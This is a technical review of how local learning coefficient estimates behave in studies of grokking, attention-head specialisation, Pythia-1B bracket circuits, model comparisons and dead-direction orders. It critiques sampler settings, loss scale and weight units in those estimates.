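The curves within single runs are less clear. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimate spiked around when the network began to diverge from ridge regression. For larger values, the spike was weak or absent, though a general late decline in the estimate may have hidden it. The evidence therefore reasonably supports the predicted increase at the lower end of the range, but it doesn't settle whether the increase occurs at the upper end.

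**Grokking.** Cullen and colleagues averaged their curves over 100 seeds and found that the LLC rose to a peak, then fell as the networks began to generalise, while training accuracy hardly changed. The pattern also appeared when they varied the task size p, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay. The Hessian trace agreed with the LLC until the end of grokking, which matters because changing only the baseline in Cai's MNIST experiment turned a rising LLC curve into a falling one.

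Cullen and colleagues attribute the later divergence of the two measures to weight decay, which they suggest simplifies the network's internal representation while sharpening the directions it still uses. The example with eleven directions shows that a finite estimate can fall in this way while λ stays the same, so the late decline needs to be checked at a lower cut-off.

Cullen and colleagues' theory also supports the fall less clearly than their measurements do. For p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, their formula for memorising solutions puts λ between about 2,800 and 27,100, while their formula for generalising solutions gives a higher value, about 80,900. The formulas aren't strictly comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as frozen and leaves out its weights. They allow that a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has, but it would have to use fewer than about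 340 for the generalising value to fall below the upper memorising value. The fall in the estimate is well established, but its interpretation as a move to a solution with lower λ is not.

### How much it changes

Hoogland and colleagues' comparison of two losses shows that the size of a change in the LLC can depend on which loss is used. Their training loss averages the prediction errors at every position in a sequence, but those predictions share much of the same context and so aren't independent examples. A proper likelihood would score only the final prediction in each sequence, with the sequence's length chosen at random. They used both losses to estimate the LLC of selected regression checkpoints. The checkpoints ranked in the same order under both, and the estimates were nearly the same except at the last checkpoint, where the training loss gave a higher one.

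These losses have the same average over all possible data, so they have the same λ, curvatures and units. This is about as easy as a comparison between two losses can be. The last checkpoint also comes after the LLC's long decline, so the decline looks smaller under the training loss. Batch noise doesn't obviously explain the gap, because scoring one random position gives noisier gradients than averaging over all of them, and the extra noise should raise the likelihood's estimate, not lower it.

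The decline may reflect a gradual change in curvature. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that it comes partly from normalisation weights shrinking to zero, which makes the output insensitive to many other weights. Suppose an earlier direction has curvature 100 and affects the output only through one such weight. If that weight shrinks from 1 to 0.05, the curvature falls to 0.25. At a cut-off of 1, the direction's contribution drops from 0.495 to 0.10, but at a cut-off of 0.01 it would hardly change. The drop is useful information about the network, but its size depends on the sampler.

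Absolute values are even harder to defend in the grokking study. The baseline training set has 1,123 examples with 53 outputs each, so the loss contains about 59,500 squared errors. If λ is half the number of curved directions, as in Cullen and colleagues' formulas, it can't exceed about 29,800 at a perfect fit to that training set. An estimate made from the training data at this width therefore can't reach the predicted 80,900, even with perfect sampling. The linear growth they observed with p and K doesn't confirm the predicted size.

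They also found that runs with higher learning rates had lower LLC peaks and shorter delays before generalisation. They interpret this as larger steps steering training away from complex solutions. Larger steps can also leave the loss further above the nearest minimum. The baseline loss is then too high and the estimate too low, which would lower the peak even if λ were the same.

Predicting when Carroll and colleagues' networks switch solutions would require absolute values in the right units. The trade-off requires a negative log-likelihood, which for their noise variance of 0.125 is four times the squared error they report. They make only qualitative predictions, so the missing factor of four doesn't affect their argument.

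The forum critic's strongest objection also concerns size. In the toy model, sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent from an example. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps exactly two features and no jump occurs, yet the LLC drifted about three times as much during training as it did at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The critic concluded that LLC drift mostly reflects general changes during training rather than circuit formation.

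Loss scale could explain much of that factor. Each feature is active in 70% of examples at the first setting, where sparsity is 0.3, and in 30% at the second. A feature affects the loss mainly when it is active, so many curvatures should be about 2.3 times larger at the first setting (0.7/0.3). Terms that need two active features would be about 5.4 times larger, the square of that ratio. Directions far above the cut-off would give the same estimate at both settings, while those far below it would give an estimate 2.3 to 5.4 times larger at the first. If the estimate grew with the loss scale as Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B, multiplying the loss by 2.3 would multiply the estimate by about 1.7.

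The threefold difference is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more the geometry changed. But dividing it by 2.3 still leaves slightly more drift in the network without a jump, which supports the narrower objection that a large change in the LLC doesn't by itself show that a circuit has formed. Repeating the runs at a sparsity of 0.7 with nβ multiplied by 2.3 would show how much of the difference remains.

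## Do comparisons between components, datasets and models hold up?

Checkpoints of one network share the same loss, data and set of moving weights. Comparing attention heads changes which weights move, comparing datasets changes the loss, and comparing models changes the whole loss landscape. Each of these changes can shift curvatures across the cut-off without changing λ. The calculations and toy examples in this section are this report's own unless a source is cited.

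### Telling attention heads apart

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced the refined LLC in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They used the two-layer language model from the previous section, which has eight attention heads per layer. To measure one head, they let only that head's weights vary. To measure it on a particular dataset, they also computed the loss on that dataset.

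They classified the heads separately, by replacing each head's output with its average and checking which predictions worsened most. Some heads attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token, two are induction heads, and the rest are "multigram" heads, which memorise common token sequences. Heads of the same type had similar LLC curves over training, and clustering the curves gave much the same groups. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences had higher final LLC estimates.

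This comparison is fairly clean because all the heads have the same number of weights, and Wang and colleagues used one loss and one set of sampler settings for all of them. The clusters hardly changed when they standardised the curves, so they don't depend on a head's overall scale. Clusters fitted to one training run also suited three others, with a few exceptions. But there are only eight curves per layer, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye because the usual measures of cluster quality worked poorly.

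These settings may make the sampler unstable for some heads. With nβ = 30, γ = 200 and ε = 0.001, the curvature cut-off is 6.7, and the chain becomes unstable in any direction with curvature above about 127. In an appendix on the Hessian, Wang and colleagues report a largest curvature of about 5,000 for the whole model during training, or 40 times that limit. A single head may have a lower maximum, and they may have measured the 5,000 on very few texts, which would exaggerate it. But if a head has directions above 127, the chain overshoots along them until it leaves the region where the loss is quadratic, and the estimate then depends on the step size. Repeating a few heads with a step size 50 times smaller, and proportionally longer chains, would show whether this happens.

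Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads but not the absolute values. The order was close to the one found by replacing each head's activations with those from another input, and similar to the one given by the Hessian traces. The whole-model curves for the LLC and the trace differed more, since the trace kept rising after induction heads formed, when the LLC had mostly levelled off. The LLC estimate is therefore not just a multiple of the trace, though the two rank the fully trained heads similarly.

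### Changing the dataset

On computer code, the multigram heads in the second layer had lower estimates than the induction heads. The two induction heads had nearly equal estimates on the training data but different estimates on code. Interventions supported this difference, because the head with the higher estimate on code mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters. The curves of the estimates on code also suggested that the two heads formed several thousand steps apart, and measurements of in-context learning with one head disabled were consistent with this.

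Wang and colleagues describe no rescaling to put the datasets on a common scale. They didn't need to correct for different average losses, since a constant cancels in the estimate, and they used cross-entropy averaged over tokens for every dataset. But the estimate still depends on how often a pattern occurs in each dataset. Suppose a pattern gives one direction a curvature of 1 in ordinary text and occurs three times as often in code, so the curvature there is 3. At a cut-off of 6.7, the direction contributes 0.065 on text and 0.155 on code. At a cut-off of 0.01, it contributes about 0.5 on both, and λ is the same. A higher estimate on code can therefore mean that more code tokens depend on the head, even if the head holds no more information about code.

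The gradient of the loss is another problem, because the network trained on a mixture of texts and its weights aren't at a minimum for code alone. At these settings, a gradient of length g lowers the estimate by about 4.5g² if the spring dominates. Publishing each head's gradient on each dataset would show whether this matters.

Distance from the minimum of the loss probably matters most in an experiment where Wang and colleagues replaced the observed tokens with the predictions of a one-layer transformer. The loss was the KL divergence from those predictions to the two-layer network's. The estimates resembled the ordinary ones at first, then fell below them around the third stage of training. The researchers interpreted this as a loss of information about simple sequences as the heads began to work together on harder ones. But the two-layer network also starts to behave differently from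 a one-layer one at that stage. This moves it away from the minimum of this KL divergence, which would lower the estimates even without a loss of information.

The experiment still led to a finding that doesn't depend on the sampler. Disrupting the path from the first-layer multigram heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets made the network worse at nested brackets from about the predicted time onward. The second-layer multigram heads also began reading more strongly from the first-layer ones together. The evidence for a circuit is therefore better than the evidence that its first-layer heads had become less complex.

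Wang and colleagues found that whole-model curves on most other datasets looked like vertically shifted copies of the original. Among four scientific subjects, mathematics was highest, followed by computer science, physics and economics. A baseline error could explain a constant shift more readily than a change in loss scale, which would usually stretch the curve. At nβ = 30, a baseline that is 0.1 nats too low adds 3 to every estimate, so the order of the subjects needs checking with fresh samples of text.

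Some stage boundaries also moved. For example, one stage shifted from 6,500–8,500 steps to 5,500–8,000. The researchers attribute this more to their change of nβ from 23 to 30 than to the datasets. If they are right, a 30% change in nβ can move a boundary by as much as 1,000 steps.

### What standard settings did to Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested the method on a larger model with a known mechanism. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each token position separately), for a total of 144 components. The task was to predict the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They identified a circuit of 26 components using only interventions. Removing the part of the circuit's activations that encodes which brackets are open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 60%.

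They ran SGLD on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, giving 24 conditions. Each had two chains of 160 steps with γ = 100, the standard setting in the reference software. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which follows the whole model at the final checkpoint. That model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38 before sampling.

| ε | nβ | Movement, in typical weight sizes | KL from original predictions | Whole-model loss afterwards |
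|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 636 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 636 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,700 | 2.96 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,700 | 6.88 | 3.53 | 7.24 |

Every chain ended outside the boundary described earlier, within which the model's predictions hardly change. The chains moved the same distance at both temperatures. They moved 2.3 times farther at the larger step size, which is the ratio that noise and the spring alone would produce, so the loss had almost no influence on how far the weights moved.

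At the smaller step size, the chain trained the whole model on the evaluation strings, and the model's loss fell from 1.38 to as low as 0.81. The mean-loss estimate was negative, which a learning coefficient cannot be, in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the settings. At ε = 10⁻⁵, its median was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700.

Ji and colleagues had also run a much larger sweep, with 49,588 estimates, at nβ = 1.77 and a very weak spring. At the final checkpoint, the whole model's loss during sampling averaged 10.56, close to the 10.83 it would get by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary. If sampling raises the loss to about the same level at every checkpoint, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the loss before sampling. Across all 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate correlated with the negative of the loss before sampling at 0.989 in one version of the task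 and 0.991 in the other. A rising curve could therefore mean only that the network was getting better at the task.

That explanation works less well later in training. After step 2,000, a constant sampled loss accounts for only 18% of the variance in one version of the task and 49% in the other. For single components, the sweep also tracked the network's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with a median correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. But the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the sweep shared a long trend with this ability but was no use for telling when the ability changed.

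The chains in the sweep hadn't settled either. Averaging only the last 60 steps instead of the whole run raised the estimates by a median factor of 1.89. If the sampled loss had risen steadily from the start, the factor would be about 1.6, so the loss was rising at least that fast. The component rankings still correlated at 0.994, so rankings can be stable even when the chains are far from equilibrium.

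### Agreement with causal effects

For a better test, Ji and colleagues used the KL divergence from the model's own predictions as the loss, and a sampler that can reject bad moves. They kept the random moves to about a tenth of each weight's typical size. All 288 runs, covering every component on two datasets, passed their convergence checks.

On bracket strings, removing a component tended to have a larger effect if its estimate was higher. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the attention heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs. The separate figures matter because an MLP has 16 times as many weights as a head, so size alone could produce some of the overall correlation. These correlations are the best evidence that the method can provide useful information about a pretrained language model, because the researchers measured the effects of removal without the sampler.

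The trace of the Fisher information, which is the Hessian of this KL, gave nearly the same ranking with less computation. Its rank correlation with the estimates was 0.997 at these settings. The agreement with removal therefore supports curvature as a guide to importance, but is little evidence that the learning coefficient adds information beyond curvature.

Agreement with removal also can't show that an estimate is close to λ. Ji and colleagues give an example in which an output has mean sθ and unit variance, and the trained weight θ is 1. λ is ½ for every positive s, but setting θ to zero causes a KL divergence of s²/2, which can be very small or very large depending on s. An estimate equal to λ would be the same for every s, so it could agree less well with removal than a rough estimate does.

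Their measurements over training fit this. For each component, they correlated changes in the trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing the component. After they adjusted for loss, weight size and time, the median correlation was 0.51, and 0.55 on a smaller set of components with fresh inputs. They also calculated the quadratic estimate at a very low temperature, where it is closer to a count of curved directions. When they adjusted for the trace as well, changes in this estimate had a correlation of 0.47 with removal effects outside the circuit but only 0.09 within it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows mainly by increasing its effects along directions that are already constrained.

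Much of the trace's correlation with removal effect comes from changes shared by the whole model. A component's trace had a correlation of 0.50 with the typical removal effect across all components, almost the same as with the component's own effect. The correlation with the effect of a random other component was 0.26. A trace curve is therefore weak evidence about when a particular head acquired its role.

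The final rank correlation was 0.64 on the synthetic strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where it was slightly negative among attention heads. Only 177 positions counted in the natural text, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and the researchers had identified the circuit only in the synthetic task. The positive result covers one model and one artificial task, which the model gets right only about 60% of the time.

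The unconfined sweep ranked components more consistently across datasets than the confined samples did, but this consistency was misleading. Its rankings correlated at 0.89 between synthetic and natural text, while the effects of removing the components correlated at only 0.35. For the confined samples, the estimates correlated at 0.61 and the removal effects, this time measured by KL, at 0.67. A ranking that hardly changes between datasets may not reflect differences in what the components do on each one.

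### Two losses on the same weights

Ji and colleagues also measured 18 components using another loss. The usual KL covers the model's whole vocabulary. The alternative covers only the model's choice among four closing brackets and excludes how much probability the model gives to closing a bracket at all. Both losses are in nats, and both sets of measurements used the same sampler settings.

On synthetic strings, the median ratio of the alternative loss's estimates to the original's was 0.68, with a rank correlation of 0.93. On natural text, the median ratio was 0.00059, with a rank correlation of 0.81. When a model is almost certain which bracket comes next, small weight changes hardly affect its choice among the four, so every curvature is small. The estimates were nearly proportional to curvature, so they were small too, and the ratio on natural text does not establish that λ fell by a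 factor of about 1,700. Only a temperature sweep for both losses could show how much of the gap would remain at other temperatures.

The earlier SGLD sweep averaged the loss over all positions, including masked ones, so the loss scale also depended on how often brackets closed. Closing brackets fill about 34% of positions in the synthetic batch and 1.1% in the natural one, so that loss would have a scale 31 times smaller on natural text. The confined experiment avoids this by dividing by the number of closing brackets, which needs no measurement.

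### Changing the units of the weights

The confined sampler moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment but moved every weight by the same absolute amount. The rank correlation with removal rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on synthetic strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text.

This changed both the overall amount of movement and its distribution, but the change in distribution is probably responsible. Both sets of estimates were almost proportional to the squared movement, so scaling all movement up or down would multiply the estimates by about the same factor and preserve their ranks. Doubling every weight's movement did preserve the ranks of the 18 components almost perfectly, at 0.975 or above.

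A study needs to choose its units before seeing the causal results, or report several. If it picks whichever units give better agreement with those results, that agreement no longer tests the method.

The choice of units also affects curves over training. At high temperatures, the estimate is proportional to half the Fisher trace, which the next table gives at the start and end of training. One version measures movement in units of the final weight sizes throughout, and the other uses each checkpoint's own weight sizes.

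| Component | Final sizes: start | Final sizes: end | Own sizes: start | Own sizes: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 0 | 5.89 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| MLP in layer 2 | 2.80 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| MLP in layer 11 | 1.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Head 0 in layer 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the same network, three of the four components become less sensitive in one set of units and more sensitive in the other. Using final sizes measures sensitivity to a fixed change in the stored weights, while using current sizes measures sensitivity to a fixed percentage change. Both measures are reasonable, but "the component became more constrained" is incomplete without specifying which one was used.

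### Comparing different models

The sampler often needs retuning for a new model, and *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists this per-model tuning among the drawbacks of the usual estimator. Tuning the sampler separately for each model can give the models different cut-offs, but using the same settings for all of them may leave some badly sampled. A comparison therefore needs a range of settings that works for every model in it.

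In their reinforcement-learning study, Elliott and colleagues use a single regret function to compare models trained under different conditions. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor for every step it takes. Arriving after six steps instead of five lowers its return by 0.059 if the factor is 0.9 and by 0.0095 if it is 0.99. If each agent were measured with its own training regret, the same mistake would count about six times as much for the agent trained with a factor of 0.9. Using one regret function removes this difference, but agents can still differ in curvature and in how far they are from a minimum.

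Lau and colleagues' comparison of optimiser settings also keeps the loss fixed. They found that ResNet18 networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower LLC estimates, and interpreted this as a sign that these settings favour simpler solutions. The estimates could also be lower because all three changes can take a network further in the same number of passes through the data. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, going further makes it more confident, which flattens the cross-entropy. In the one-weight classifier from earlier, increasing the weight from 5 to 10 reduces the curvature by a factor of nearly 150.

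A faster-trained network could have a lower estimate only because it is more confident. Comparing the ResNets at the same training loss would be a better test. If their estimates kept the same order, the explanation based on simpler solutions would be much stronger.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2026) finds a close relationship, linear in some cases, between LLC estimates and how well Pythia models tolerate compression. This is useful evidence because compression is a practical test that doesn't involve SGLD.

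A correlation between LLC estimates and compressibility doesn't show that the estimates equal λ. Quantisation, one form of compression, rounds every weight to a grid with spacing Δ. The rounding errors are roughly random noise with variance Δ²/12, so they raise a quadratic loss by about Δ²·trace(H)/24. When the spring that holds the sampler near the trained weights dominates, the LLC estimate is ½·nβ·trace(H)/γ. The loss increase and the estimate are both proportional to the trace, so they would correlate closely even if λ were the same for every model. Comparing the LLC with the trace as predictors of compressibility would show whether the LLC adds anything.

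### A measurement that doesn't depend on the loss scale

Shirodkar studies degeneracy without sampling. A dead direction is one where a small movement has no first-order effect on the network's predictions. If moving a distance t changes the predictions in proportion to t^k, the whole number k is the direction's order. The KL then grows as t^(2k), and the learning coefficient along that one line is 1/(2k).

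To find k, the method uses each layer's inputs and gradients to look for a dead direction. It then moves the saved weights along this direction and measures the Fisher information in that direction at each distance t. The Fisher information grows as t^(2(k−1)), so k follows from the slope on a graph with logarithmic axes. Multiplying the loss by a constant or rescaling the distance shifts the line without changing its slope. The method also doesn't require choosing an inverse temperature or a spring.

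For example, a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights may all be zero. If the unit squares positive inputs, increasing all those weights by t changes its output in proportion to t³, so k = 3. With the smoother GELU activation, k = 2. Shirodkar recovered values of 3.00 and about 2.0, respectively, in vision transformers trained from scratch. In small networks trained with four common optimisers, the results were between 2.98 and 3.00, where theory predicts 3.

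The method works only where such a direction has formed. A fine-tuned vision transformer had no such units, and a deep transformer trained with the Muon optimiser had no direction clean enough to determine an order from. Some network symmetries produce the same slope as k = 2, so Shirodkar has to identify them by their Fisher information, which is much smaller than an ordinary direction's (a million times smaller in one case).

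The order of one direction also differs from the LLC. For example, when a GELU unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, its effect on the loss near zero is roughly proportional to a²b². Moving both weights together gives k = 2 and a coefficient of ¼, but λ for the pair is ½, as in the crossing valleys described earlier. Shirodkar combines directions into a full λ only for models whose singular sets and crossings can all be listed. Orders are therefore a good check on claims about particular flat directions, but they can't yet replace an LLC estimate for a language model.

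### Ranks, ratios and absolute values

The next table sorts the main claims by what they use from the estimates.

| Claim | Uses | Check or normalisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of one type have similar curves (Wang and colleagues) | Shape | Several cut-offs and a smaller step size |
| One induction head has the higher estimate on code (Wang and colleagues) | Rank, one loss | Each head's gradient on code |
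| Induction heads have higher estimates on code than on the training data (Wang and colleagues) | Rank, two losses | Gradients, and a full temperature sweep on each dataset |
| Components with higher estimates matter more (Ji and colleagues) | Rank | Weight units chosen in advance, and confined samples |
| Certain optimiser settings favour simpler networks (Lau and colleagues) | Rank, several networks | Equal training loss, and several cut-offs |
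| Estimates are linearly related to compressibility (Urdshals and colleagues) | Ratio | The same loss and weight units, and a comparison with the trace |
| A unit has a dead direction of order 3 (Shirodkar) | Absolute value | No loss normalisation, but a clean direction |

Claims about ranks under one loss are the easiest to defend, whereas a change of units can reverse a ranking across two losses.

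Saying that one head is twice as complex as another requires their curvatures to be distributed alike relative to the cut-off, which matching nβ doesn't ensure. Adding estimates can also mislead. For the eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer, Ji and colleagues got 3.90 when all eight moved together and 4.14 when they added the separate estimates. Under the quadratic formula, the joint estimate falls below the sum when heads affect the output in overlapping ways. Removing heads can show the opposite pattern. At step 32,000, removing all eight together lowered the model's score by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08.

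An estimate can give an absolute value of λ only if it stops growing as the temperature falls. As nβ/γ rose from 10,000 to one million in Pythia-1B, the quadratic estimate grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase. The next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4, as more of the very flat directions rose above the cut-off. No choice of units or baseline converts the estimate to λ at those settings, so a statement such as "this head has a learning coefficient of 20" is unsupported unless it includes the settings.
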